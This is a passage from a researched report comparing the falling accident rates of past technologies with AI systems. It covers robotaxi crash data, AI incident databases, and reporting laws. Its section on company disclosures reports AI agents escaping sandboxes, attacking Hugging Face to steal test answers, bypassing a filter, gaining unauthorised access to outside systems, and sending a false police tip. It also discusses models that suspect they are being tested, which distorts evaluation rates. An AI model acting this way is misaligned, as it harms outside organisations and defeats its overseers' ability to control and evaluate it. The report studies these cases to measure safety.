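Sellers of software also pay for little of the damage they cause. Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights, put its losses at $500 million and sued CrowdStrike, which replied that its contract capped its liability at less than $10 million. Such caps are common, and they give sellers less reason to spend money on preventing failures. A revised EU directive treats software as a product from December 9, 2026, which makes it easier for people harmed by a defect to claim compensation. It does not cover business losses like Delta's.

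### The PHP flaws of October 2026

The programming language PHP runs on 70% of websites, according to *PHP2Shell* (Constantin, 2026). "A small group of volunteers and PHP Foundation contractors" handles its security, according to *How the PHP Security Team Handles Your Reports* (Daubois, 2026). On October 21, 2026, the project fixed two critical flaws in how PHP handles memory and errors. Either could let an outsider take control of a server under the right conditions.

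The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) explains why the repair took so long. A developer noticed the first signs of one flaw in 2024, but each proposed repair risked breaking other software or creating new weaknesses, nobody knew of a practical attack, and the security team could not agree on what to do. The foundation calls the delay "a structural failure". On August 11, 2026, OpenAI and the security firm Calif, both using AI to search for flaws, independently reported the same underlying problem, and Calif's report showed that an attacker could exploit it. The repair then became the foundation's top security priority but still took ten weeks.

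Once a patch is released, attackers can compare the old code with the new to find the flaw, and each server stays exposed until its owner updates it. In this case, attacks began days before the patches were released. Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*, dates the first attempts to October 17 and notes that many servers run outdated versions of PHP.

The damage was smaller than many people had feared. By October 26, one laboratory's monitoring systems had recorded more than 50,000 attack requests from over 600 addresses, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*. The only confirmed break-ins were on a researcher's deliberately vulnerable decoy servers. Irei (2026), in *PHP2Shell postmortem*, asked whether the industry had overreacted. It is hard to tell, because rapid updating may have limited the damage.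 In November the project fixed seven more critical flaws, including one that an October fix had only partly addressed (Arghire, 2026, *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities*).

Attackers are probably the main reason that safety learning is weaker in software than in aviation. They study each safety measure and look for a way around it, whereas ice and metal fatigue do not adapt. A repair can therefore remove one fault permanently without lowering the rate of successful attacks. Developers also keep adding code, which brings new flaws. Even a real improvement is hard to demonstrate because nobody has a good measure of exposure. Airlines count departures, but no one counts hours of software use or attempted attacks worldwide.

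### What it costs to make software safe

Some software has very few faults, and the Therac-25, a Canadian radiation therapy machine, showed why medicine and aviation need such software. Between 1985 and 1987 the machine gave six patients massive overdoses, and several of them died. Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner reconstructed the accidents in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (1993). One fault could leave the machine set up for the wrong kind of beam if an operator corrected a typing mistake within about eight seconds. The older Therac-20 had the same fault, but separate hardware stopped the beam before it could hurt anyone. The manufacturer had removed that hardware protection from the Therac-25 and relied on software instead.

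The manufacturer of the Therac-25 radiation therapy machine made risk estimates about as unrealistic as those of the early Shuttle managers. It put the chance of the computer selecting the wrong energy at one in 100 billion. After the second overdose, it modified a switch and announced that safety had improved by a factor of at least 100,000, but four more overdoses followed.

The Space Shuttle's flight software shows how much reliability can cost. Charles Fishman, in *They Write the Right Stuff* (1996), reports that the last 11 versions of the 420,000-line program had 17 errors in total. He estimates that commercial software of similar complexity would have had about 5,000. About 260 people worked on the program, with a budget of $35 million a year, or about $83 a year per line of code.

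Airliner software goes through a similar process. If a failure could destroy the plane, developers must trace the code to written requirements, test every condition that affects a decision, and have other people check the work. They must also assess every later change, so updates are slow and rare. Regulators want catastrophic failures to happen less than once in a billion flight hours. Proving that from experience would take three billion hours without a failure, by the rule of three, or several decades of flying by all the world's airlines. Regulators therefore certify software mostly on how engineers developed it. This works well against coding errors but less well against bad requirements. The MCAS software on the 737 MAX, for example, largely followed a dangerous specification.

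### Leveson's steam engines

Leveson compared software with high-pressure steam engines in a 1992 lecture. Engineers had put those engines into wide use before anyone understood why boilers exploded, and she thought software was spreading the same way. Early safety devices often failed because their designers lacked a sound theory of what caused the accidents. Manufacturers and investigators blamed operators for mistakes that the design had made likely.

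Developers still have no general theory that predicts how often a large program will fail, and companies still blame employees who click on malicious links. A server owner who delays an update for fear of breaking a website is like the steamboat engineer who tied down a safety valve to keep the boat moving.

The comparison with boilers fails partly because software is harder to test. If a boiler holds at one and a half times its working pressure, an inspector can be fairly confident that it will hold at normal pressure. Software has no such safety margin, since a program can work with 20 inputs and crash on the 21st. Boiler engineers also faced no intelligent attackers, and the laws of physics did not change while they studied them.

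A software repair costs almost nothing to copy, which gives software one large advantage over boilers. The Franklin Institute's findings took more than a decade to reach many boiler operators. Server owners around the world could get PHP's repair on the day of its release, although each still had to install it.

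## Automated driving as an early test on an AI system

Robotaxis, or driverless taxis, have the best-measured accident record of any AI system because both their crashes and their miles are counted. The US government requires companies to report crashes, and Waymo, a robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, publishes its mileage. Waymo says its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Per mile, they have far fewer injury crashes than human drivers in the same areas. Deaths are too rare for an equally firm comparison.

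### The Standing General Order

The crash reports come from an order that NHTSA sent to 108 companies in June 2021, according to FreightWaves' *Daimler, Navistar, Volvo ordered to report autonomous truck crashes*. This Standing General Order covers automated driving systems, which do all the driving at least under some conditions, and Level 2 driver assistance, which steers and brakes while a human watches the road. Companies must report a crash if the system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before it, so they can't leave out a crash because the software handed over control just before the impact.

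NHTSA has amended the order three times. The first amendment only changed how companies file reports. The second took effect in May 2023 and, among other changes, gave companies five days to report less serious crashes (Walters and Watkins, 2023, *NHTSA Amends Standing General Order on Reporting ADS- and ADAS-Involved Crashes*). The current version, NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), has been in force since June 16, 2025. It gives companies five days to report a crash that kills someone, sends someone to hospital, sets off an airbag or hits a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist. For automated driving systems, the same deadline applies if any vehicle needs towing. Companies list less serious crashes of automated vehicles in a monthly report, mainly if the damage probably exceeds $1,000. Fines can reach $27,874 per violation per day.

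Before 2025, companies had to report the most serious crashes within one day, and they had to report every crash of an automated vehicle, however slight. NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements* argues that the one-day deadline was a burden with little benefit, since the agency's own follow-up often took several days. Consumer Reports criticised a different change, which ended reports of Level 2 crashes whose only serious consequence was a tow. Because companies no longer have to report every slight crash, a fall in the total number of robotaxi crash reports after June 2025 is not evidence of safer driving.

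The largest gap in the data is mileage, which the order does not require companies to report. Only Waymo publishes enough mileage data to calculate a crash rate. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) therefore warns against using crash counts alone to compare companies. The order also covers only crashes, so near misses and traffic violations don't appear. Companies can ask NHTSA to keep their descriptions of a crash confidential.

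### Waymo's results

Waymo's researchers have published their comparisons in a peer-reviewed journal, *Traffic Injury Prevention*. Kusano and colleagues (2024) found that Waymo's cars had 80% fewer injury crashes and 55% fewer police-reported crashes than human drivers over 7.1 million miles. Their 2025 paper covered 56.7 million miles and separated crashes into 11 types. The results call for caution because the researchers work for Waymo, but the company publishes its mileage and a list of the crashes so that others can repeat the calculation.

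The newest figures, through June 2026, use the same method. The human benchmark comes from police records and traffic estimates in the same areas, weighted towards the parts of each city where Waymo drives most.

| Worst outcome of the crash | Waymo crashes | Expected from human drivers | Difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | −95% | −85% to −99% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | −82% | −77% to −85% |
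| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | −82% | −79% to −85% |

The counts are calculated from Waymo's published percentages and differences. The intervals use the Poisson distribution to allow for chance in Waymo's crashes, but they treat the human benchmark as exact. This makes them somewhat too narrow, and they also don't account for possible bias in the benchmark.

The improvement varies a lot between types of injury crash:

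| Type of injury crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | −97% |
| Between vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| Cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |
| Motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | −82% |
| Front of one vehicle into the rear of another | 169 | 88 | −48% |

Nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes are front-to-rear, and in most of the serious ones another driver hits the Waymo. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, compared crash reports from all automated driving companies with a national sample of police-reported crashes. In the more serious rear-end crashes, automated cars struck another vehicle about 0.12 times as often as they were struck. For human drivers the ratio is 1. An automated car could cause others to hit it by braking abruptly, but other drivers don't seem to run into Waymo's cars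 more often than into ordinary ones.

### Outside checks and the choice of benchmark

The best independent check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the description of every reported crash from July 2021 to December 2024 and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police. Only 22% of the 736 valid cases met this standard, including some doubtful ones. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. Waymo's rate was 68% lower (95% interval: 60% to 75%).

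A robotaxi company reports nearly every crash, but human drivers fail to report about a third of their injury crashes to the police. Waymo corrects for this by raising the human injury crash rate by nearly half. Without the correction, its 82% reduction in injury crashes would be about 74%, and the number of people it says avoided injuries would fall from at least 841 to roughly 510.

The area used for the benchmark matters even more. Waymo estimates that human drivers in San Francisco would have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues found 1.27. Their figure covers the whole urban region, including Oakland and quieter suburbs, and counts only crashes that police recorded. Waymo's benchmark probably reflects the streets its cars use more closely. Compared with 1.27, Waymo's rate of 0.67 in San Francisco would still be about half the human rate, even though it includes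 injuries too minor for most people to report.

Another objection is that many robotaxis are empty, so they have nobody inside to hurt. Teoh and colleagues found no occupants in 48% of the Waymo crashes they counted. Jang found that 28% of more serious driverless crashes injured someone, compared with 66% for human drivers. Leaving out empty cars raises the driverless share to 44%, so empty cars explain about 42% of the gap. Empty cars can't explain the whole reduction in Waymo's injury crashes, because airbags deploy whether or not anyone is on board, and crashes with an airbag deployment fell by just as much.

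Insurance claims data do not depend on police reports. In a study by Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re, Waymo's cars had 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers over 25.3 million miles. Compared with people driving recent car models, the reductions were 86% and 90%, so newer safety equipment explains little of the difference. The injury reductions are less certain because Waymo's cars had only two injury claims.

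Each of these studies covers only some driving conditions. Waymo's comparison leaves out freeways, and the cities it covers get almost no snow. The cars use only roads that Waymo has already mapped (Quartz, 2026). The human average also includes drunk and distracted drivers, so a lower crash rate doesn't show that Waymo drives better than a careful, sober person.

### How many miles it takes to compare deaths

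Americans had 1.10 road deaths per 100 million miles in 2025. If a fleet has the same death rate λ per mile, the probability of no deaths in n miles is

P(0) = e^(−λn)

This falls to 5% when λn is about 3, the rule of three used earlier for spacecraft. The fleet must therefore drive 3/λ miles without a death, or about 273 million, to show with 95% confidence that it is no worse than average. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation made this calculation in *Driving to Safety* (2016) and got 275 million miles from a slightly lower death rate. A hundred test cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need more than 12 years to drive that far. Kalra and Paddock concluded that companies could not prove safety by test driving alone before putting the cars into service.

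Waymo had driven almost 273 million miles by the end of June 2026 and was adding about 50 million every three months, so it must have passed 273 million in July. But Bauranov's *A Crash Course for Robotaxis* (2026) reports two deaths in 200 million miles by February 2026, which it calls somewhat better than the human rate. With two deaths, the 3 in the formula becomes 6.3, and the fleet needs about 570 million miles instead. At its current pace, Waymo would reach that distance around the end of 2027 if there were no more deaths.

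The national death rate is a poor benchmark, however. A crash between a Waymo and another car counts fully against Waymo, whoever caused it, while the national rate spreads each death over the miles of every vehicle involved. The national rate also includes freeway driving. Teoh and colleagues' data allow a fairer comparison. Human drivers in Waymo's areas were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes over 222 billion miles off the freeways, or 2.2 per 100 million miles. At that rate, the expected number of fatal crashes in Waymo's first 200 million miles would be 4.4. If the two deaths in Waymo's record were in separate crashes, the chance of two or fewer fatal crashes would be about 18%. Waymo's record is therefore better than that of human drivers, but the difference could be due to luck. Waymo considers its mileage too low for a separate comparison of deaths.

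### Is there a learning curve?

There is only weak evidence that Waymo's crash rate has fallen since it removed the human driver. Teoh and colleagues found that the rate dropped by a third between 2023 and 2024, from 1.75 to 1.18 police-reportable crashes per million miles. It fell in both Phoenix and San Francisco, so a change in the mix of cities doesn't explain the drop. But there were only 16 crashes in 2023, and a difference this large could easily be due to chance. The injury crash rate fell further, from 0.66 to 0.20 per million miles, but those rates are based on only six crashes in 2023 and eight in 2024.

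Waymo's later updates show no clear improvement in safety. Its injury crashes were 82% below the human benchmark at about 170 million, 220 million and 271 million miles. The reduction in serious crashes rose from 92% to 94% and then 95%, but at Waymo's current benchmark rate, all three percentages correspond to about three serious crashes, so the company probably drove another 100 million miles without one. Even if its serious crash rate had not changed, there was about a one in six chance of that. The latest count could also rise, because Waymo lists a case as "unknown" until it obtains the police report.

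The other available series is no clearer. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) divided automated-driving incidents by the miles driven in California between December 2020 and November 2024. The rate averaged 1.67 incidents per million miles, and its downward trend was not statistically significant (p = 0.274). The incident count also included incidents from other states.

Software updates make a learning curve harder to measure, because each release can change how every car in the fleet drives. Waymo mostly pools data across releases, since each release alone would have too few crashes to analyse. In *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), Jang modelled 648 Waymo crashes over about 116 million miles, with separate effects for cities and software versions. The model based only 12% to 46% of each city's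 estimated risk on that city's own record and the rest on data from the other cities. A city's own data are therefore still an unreliable guide to its risk, and there are even less data for each software version within a city.

The safety of automated driving may have improved fastest before driverless service began. A 2017 study by Teoh and Kidd found that Google's self-driving cars, a project that later became Waymo, had 64% fewer crashes than human drivers while test drivers could still take over. Waymo also used simulation to find faults that early airlines discovered only through crashes. A forecast based on data from the first driverless ride onward leaves out this earlier stage.

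### Cruise, Tesla and the school buses

Waymo's record also comes from the company that survived. An Uber test car killed a pedestrian in 2018, and Uber's programme did not last. Cruise, owned by General Motors, was Waymo's main rival until October 2, 2023. That day, a hit-and-run driver in San Francisco knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise robotaxi, which braked but ran over her. The software did not detect her under the car, so the car tried to pull over and dragged her 20 feet. Cruise then filed a crash report that left out the dragging. The company lost its operating permit, its chief executive resigned, and General Motors eventually closed the business.

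Cruise's driverless cars had 38 police-reportable crashes in 2023, compared with 16 for Waymo. Cruise may have been more dangerous, but calculating crash rates would require comparable mileage figures. A base rate taken from Waymo alone probably makes automated driving look safer than it was across the industry.

Tesla's robotaxi record is even harder to judge. The company opened a service in Austin in June 2025, but its incident summaries in the federal database are redacted, according to Bauranov. Outsiders can't determine how often Tesla's software was at fault without those summaries, or calculate a crash rate without published driverless mileage. Waymo's results are not evidence of how safe Tesla's service is, because the two companies use different software and sensors.

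A low crash rate can also hide a specific fault. Bauranov reports that Waymo's cars illegally passed stopped school buses more than 20 times in the last school year. Passing a bus isn't a crash, so the Standing General Order would not cover it unless the car hit something. Human drivers also pass stopped school buses illegally, and without a rate for each group it is hard to say which does so more often. But a fault in Waymo's software can affect every car running that software.

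### Bauranov's case for sharing lessons

Bauranov, a consultant who used to research aviation safety, argues that robotaxi companies keep repeating one another's accidents. Eight months after the Cruise accident, a Waymo hit a metal barrier while turning. Like the Cruise car, it then tried to pull over, pushing the barrier along and scraping five parked cars. In both cases the software moved the car after an impact when it should have kept it still.

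He wants NHTSA to treat such a failure much as aviation regulators treat a dangerous fault in an aircraft. The agency would describe the unsafe behaviour and set a deadline by which every company must test for it and fix it in its own way. He also proposes common categories for incidents, independent public analysis of the most important incidents, and reports of near misses, sensor failures and remote takeovers. Companies could also report problems confidentially, as pilots do to NASA.

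Robotaxis have some advantages over early aircraft here. There are few companies, the cars record what happened, and a repair can reach a whole fleet as a software update. But Bauranov overstates the precedent when he writes that flying is 1,000 times safer than in the 1970s, since the risk per boarding fell about 40-fold in Barnett and Reig Torra's worldwide series. His goal of "zero repeats" is also too strict a measure of progress, because a fault that recurs once in 100 million miles is much less serious than one that recurs every week.

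The proposal would reduce companies' lead over competitors, and NHTSA lost a quarter of its staff in 2025. Waymo provides more than 95% of American robotaxi rides, so for now most of the lessons would go from Waymo to far less experienced newcomers.

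## What the records of AI incidents show so far

For most AI systems other than robotaxis, the public record lists incidents but doesn't measure how much the systems are used. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives 362 incidents for 2025 in the best-known database, up from 233 in 2024 and fewer than 100 a year until 2022. Without a measure of use, these increases don't show whether AI became more dangerous to use.

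### How the main lists find their cases

The best-known list is the AI Incident Database, which opened in 2020. Anyone can submit a published report of an event in which AI allegedly caused harm or nearly did, and human editors decide whether to include it. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) counted 962 incidents in the database in March 2025. The database's numbering had reached 1,697 by September 21, 2026, so the editors added more than 700 incidents in 18 months.

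The editors sometimes add incidents years after they happened, so the counts for past years keep changing, as Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025) notes. In September 2026, for example, the editors added the case of a Kansas police lieutenant who had used number-plate cameras to follow his estranged wife and was arrested in 2022.

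The OECD, an international organisation of mostly rich countries, tracks AI incidents automatically. Its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes a news service that processes over 150,000 articles a day. Language models then sort the events that involve AI into incidents (which caused harm), hazards (which plausibly could have) and unrelated news. According to Stanford HAI, the monthly count peaked at 435 in January 2026. By early November, the *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* listed about 18,700 incidents and hazards in total.

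The newest list, the Loss of Control Observatory, covers AI systems that ignore instructions, deceive their users or get around restrictions. A British think tank, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, runs it with government money and collects the cases from users' posts on X, according to The News International's *AI 'loss of control' cases nearly double in a month* (2026). The Observatory logged 306 cases in July 2026, up from 158 in June, and 1,664 in the year so far, according to Sina's *报告称2026年已记录1664起AI失控事件，7月环比增93.76%* (2026).

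The near-doubling from June to July may exaggerate the trend. If the total of 1,664 runs to the end of July, the months from January to May averaged 240 cases each. In that case, June had unusually few cases, and July was only 28% above the earlier average. However, InternetUA's *Кількість випадків неконтрольованої поведінки штучного інтелекту подвоїлась за місяць* (2026) reports that the last two months were the highest on record. If those months are June and July, the total must include several hundred cases from August.

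### Crimes, accidents and a mouse

The lists cover a wide range of harm. *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media*, an OECD paper, sorts media reports into 14 themes, including fake images and video, child safety, cyberattacks, privacy and health. In September 2026 the AI Incident Database added a case in which an AI note-taker wrote in an Australian patient's medical record that she took psychedelic mushrooms. It also added the cases of a Florida man accused of making fake nude images of a former neighbour and a student who reportedly used ChatGPT to plan a knife attack on three five-year-old boys in Zurich.

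Only the note-taking error is an accident in the sense used for steamboats and aircraft. In the other two cases, a person allegedly meant to do harm and used the software to help. Counting those cases as accidents would be like counting every car used in a crime as a crash, which would greatly change road statistics.

The incidents vary just as much in severity. In late October 2026, the OECD monitor listed students cheating on an exam with smart glasses and the theft of $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, each as one incident. It classed an AI-guided injection into a mouse's brain as an incident, although nobody reported any harm, and Poland's purchase of military drones as a hazard. According to one entry on the Binance theft, hackers used AI to find weaknesses and launder the money, but according to another, human hackers carried out the theft without AI. OECD's *Record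 Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026) is a single entry in the monitor that covers all of the Observatory's July cases.

Most of the Observatory's own cases caused no significant harm, but its researchers see a growing share involving serious deception, according to The News International's *AI loss of control incidents hit record high* (2026).

All three lists also miss cases. The AI Incident Database leans towards English-language media and prominent events, and Richards and colleagues say sampling bias heavily affects its statistics. Newspapers rarely report a chatbot error that makes someone lose a day's work.

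### When reports double and use triples

Suppose people have 1 billion conversations with an AI assistant in one year and 3 billion in the next, while recorded incidents rise from 100 to 200. The recorded rate falls by a third, from 100 to about 67 incidents per billion conversations, even though the number of incidents doubles.

The true rate also depends on the share of incidents that somebody records:

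| Share of incidents recorded | True incidents, first year | True incidents, second year | Change in true rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% in both years | 1,000 | 2,000 | −33% |
| Rises from 10% to 20% | 1,000 | 1,000 | −67% |
| Falls from 10% to 5% | 1,000 | 4,000 | +33% |

The same doubling of reports could therefore come from a much safer system or a more dangerous one. For real AI systems, outsiders don't know how much the systems are used or what share of incidents is recorded.

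Rough figures suggest that recorded incidents may have fallen recently relative to use. The AI Incident Database's yearly count rose by 55% between 2024 and 2025, while ChatGPT's weekly users doubled from 400 million in February 2025 to 800 million that October, according to OpenAI. This is only weak evidence, because many incidents have nothing to do with ChatGPT, and a weekly user may send one message or a thousand.

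A change in what people post is a more plausible explanation for the Observatory's July figure than growth in use, since AI use surely didn't double in a month. OpenAI's agents attacked another company that month, and the news may have led users to report behaviour they would previously have ignored. The Observatory cautions that its numbers depend on how widely people use AI tools and how willing they are to talk about problems. The systems may also have become worse, and the counts can't separate these explanations.

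The OECD has tried dividing the number of AI incidents by the volume of AI news, which it can measure. *AI incidents analysis and trends* (2026), a conference presentation on the OECD's incident monitor, reports that incidents rose in number but stayed stable relative to all AI-related events. The monitor's website now describes their share of AI news as falling. This share helps show whether the press has become more alarmed, but a wave of stories about AI investment would lower it without any change in safety.

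### What the companies disclosed in 2026

The most serious known failures of AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) happened inside the companies that build them. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a research environment and into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. They were trying to steal the solutions to a test, according to CERT-EU, the cybersecurity service of the EU institutions. CERT-EU also notes three incidents in which Anthropic's Claude models gained unauthorised access to several organisations' systems.

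OpenAI then began publishing incident reports under a new disclosure framework. It released the first six in September (Forlini, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*, 2026) and had published 19 cases by October 16 (Forlini, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, 2026).

Other counts are far higher. California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November, accusing it of making deceptive safety claims and putting the public at risk, Scripps News reported in *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026). The attorney general's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. In *AI: Frontier AI ‘Incidents’ go from a Trickle to a Flood*, Parekh (2026) cites a September Axios report that OpenAI,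 Anthropic and outside researchers were examining tens of thousands of episodes.

These figures count different things, so they don't contradict each other. The count in the tens of thousands includes tests in which researchers tried to make a model misbehave, and it covers at least two companies. Without common definitions, no one can say how many of those episodes an aviation investigator would call accidents, near misses or neither.

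The known harm is small relative to the number of episodes. Parekh lists a shutdown of the programmers' service RubyGems, a breach of an Australian government website, and 53 images from ChatGPT users that OpenAI's agents posted on image-hosting sites. The agents also sent more than 16,000 requests to a United Nations data site and bypassed a filter meant to stop them. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, still considers the Hugging Face attack the most severe case.

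Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes Claude taking unintended actions on real websites, some of them run by US government agencies. In most cases the model worked around a restriction when it should have stopped. In one case a Claude model sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations. None of these agent cases is known to have killed or injured anyone.

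Disclosure often came late. The complaint alleges that OpenAI learned of the Hugging Face attack only when Hugging Face told it days afterwards. Forlini reports that OpenAI rated two of the October cases "critical" but did not discover or disclose them until months after they happened. The Australian breach took place in June, and the government heard about it in September. Any list of AI incidents is therefore likely to be least complete for the most recent months, as in aviation.

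Detection may be getting faster. When an agent escaped its sandbox (a closed-off computing environment) on September 20, OpenAI's monitoring flagged it within 15 minutes, though staff took two and a half hours to stop the training run. But this is one case, and detection times are known only for escapes that were discovered.

Company filings add little to the record of AI incidents. In one study, researchers found only 4 of 307 incidents in them. Companies write filings for investors and can usually leave out events too small to affect the business, so the absence of the other 303 doesn't prove concealment. Since 2023, editors of the AI Incident Database have asked developers and users of the systems involved to respond publicly, but Richards and colleagues found responses for only 5.8% of new incidents.

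### Repeated tests as a rate

Repeated tests come closest to providing an accident rate with a proper denominator. A developer runs successive models through a set of scenarios and records every failure, so the number of chances to fail is known exactly and failures are counted whether or not the press reports them.

Anthropic runs one such test in a sandbox it has deliberately weakened. Claude Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, and the later Mythos 5.2 did so in 3.1%, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). That 92% drop would be too large to attribute to chance even with only 50 scenarios per model. The rate for Claude Opus 5.5, another recent model, was 3.3%, and Anthropic would need about 60,000 scenarios per model to show that Mythos 5.2 is better.

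The main weakness of this evidence is that a model may notice the test. Help Net Security reports that Mythos 5.2 voiced suspicion of being tested more often than other recent Claude models, which Anthropic says makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict. In a separate test described in the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), a pre-release version considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which checks whether a model behaves as its developers intend.

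Let s be the share of scenarios in which the model suspects a test, a its failure rate when it does, and b its failure rate when it doesn't. The measured rate is then

m = s·a + (1 − s)·b

If suspicion makes no difference, the model fails 3.1% of the time whether or not it suspects a test. But if it suspects a test 96% of the time and never fails when it does, it fails in 78% of the remaining cases (0.031/0.04). This is an extreme case, and the 3.1% and 96% figures come from different tests. A model can also suspect a test without changing what it does. Still, when a model is suspicious nearly all the time, a low overall failure rate is very little evidence of how it behaves when it isn't.

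Test rates also don't translate directly into accident rates, because a weakened sandbox is easier to escape than a properly secured one, and real users give models tasks that no tester thought of. Comparing companies is difficult too. Stanford HAI found that almost all leading developers publish results on standard capability tests, but few do so for safety and related concerns.

### What reporting laws would add

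By November 2025, only China, the EU, California and South Korea had adopted incident-reporting duties specific to general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2026). The duties differ a lot. China's 2023 rules, for example, require companies to report illegal content, which has little to do with accidents.

Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring or medical devices, to report serious incidents to national regulators. These include deaths, serious damage to health or property, and breaches of fundamental rights. Providers generally have 15 days to report, but less time for deaths and disruption of critical infrastructure. Article 55 requires makers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. *EU's first AI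 Act case marks a threshold for AI agents* (Linford, 2026) reports that the Office sent its first enforcement requests under the Act in October 2026, to OpenAI and Anthropic, over their escaped agents.

California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, gives developers of the most advanced models 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's emergency office, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. It also creates a channel for the public to report incidents. From 2027, the office must publish a yearly summary without names. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, sets a 72-hour deadline.

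These laws would collect cases that never reach the news, using the same definitions for every company in a jurisdiction. But the thresholds for reporting are high. California's definition of loss of control requires a death or injury, although another part of the law covers models that deceive their developer to escape its controls, so OpenAI might not have had to report an attack like the one on Hugging Face. The attorney general brought the November lawsuit under unfair-competition and public-nuisance law, and accuses OpenAI of refusing to give details of all the incidents it knows about.

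None of these laws seems to require companies to report how much people use their systems. The US order on robotaxi crashes doesn't require this either. For AI agents, hours of operation or the number of completed tasks could serve as a rough denominator for incident rates.

Mandatory reports are also a poor way to learn about near misses. Wei and Heim reviewed nine industries, including aviation, nuclear power and medicine, and found that few reporting systems work well for both learning and punishment, because people who fear a fine don't report. They recommend considering several separate systems. NASA's confidential reporting system earned pilots' trust partly because NASA does not regulate airlines.

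## How fast the rates fell, and which technologies the comparison leaves out

Accident rates fell for every technology with a long record, with halving times ranging from about six years for computer misuse in England and Wales to about 36 years for nuclear reactors. Where a rate covers several years, the table dates it to the middle of that period.

| Technology and measure | First rate | Latest rate | Years between | Halving time | Harm | Quality of data |
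|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Western steamboats: boiler explosions per billion person-miles | 38 (1825–29) | 2.3 (1853–60) | 30 | 7 years | About 3,000 deaths by 1860, then at least 1,100 on the *Sultana* | Good counts, but rough later estimates of traffic |
| US railways: worker deaths per 100,000 workers a year | 280 (1889) | 8.0 (1998–2002) | 111 | 22 years | Nearly 12,000 deaths of all kinds in 1907 alone | Two sources that may not be comparable |
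| US roads: deaths per 100 million VMT | 24.08 (1921) | 1.10 (2025) | 104 | 23 years | About 4.05 million deaths, 1900–2024 | Good since the 1920s |
| World airlines: passenger deaths per million boardings | 2.9 (1968–77) | 0.073 (2018–22) | 48 | 9 years | Roughly 40,000 passenger deaths since 1968 | Very good |
| Orbital rockets: failures per 100 launches | 58 (1957–60) | 3.8 (2021–26) | 65 | 17 years | About 520 failures, nearly all without deaths | Good |
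| Power reactors: accidents per 1,000 reactor-years | 10 (1963) | 4 (2010) | 47 | 36 years | Up to 4,000 projected deaths from Chernobyl, about 2,300 after Fukushima | Incomplete public lists |
| EU chemical plants: major accidents per 1,000 sites a year | 2.7 (2000–14) | Under 2.0 (2019–22) | 13 | About 30 years or less | At least 3,787 deaths at Bhopal, in India | Late reports and changing membership |
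| Computer misuse in England and Wales: cases a year | 1.8 million (2016/17) | 686,000 (2024/25) | 8.5 | 6 years | $20.9 billion in US online crime losses in 2025, mostly fraud | Good survey, but short |
| Waymo: police-reportable crashes per million miles | 1.75 (2023) | 1.18 (2024) | 1 | No clear trend | Two deaths in the first 200 million miles | Excellent mileage, but few crashes |

The airline total is a rough estimate from the risk in each period and the number of passengers.

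Rockets improved quickly until the 1970s and have barely improved since, so the single halving time of 17 years in the table describes neither period. By contrast, the risk on American roads and the world's airlines has fallen fairly steadily for many decades.

The first rate the table lists for a technology is rarely from its earliest years. The series for cars and reactors, for example, both start later.

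Estimates of how fast a rate fell can differ even when the records are good. The National Safety Council puts the American road death rate at 18.65 per 100 million miles in 1923 and 1.38 in 2023, which gives a halving time of 27 years. Federal figures for the same two years give 25 years.

### Three formulas for a falling rate

The exponential decline in time, r(t) = r₀·e^(−kt), takes no account of how much people use a technology. The power law makes the rate depend on cumulative exposure N instead:

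r(N) = a·N^(−b)

To get the total number of accidents A, one adds up the rate over all the exposure so far. If b is below 1,

A(N) = ∫₀ᴺ a·n^(−b) dn = a·N^(1−b)/(1 − b)

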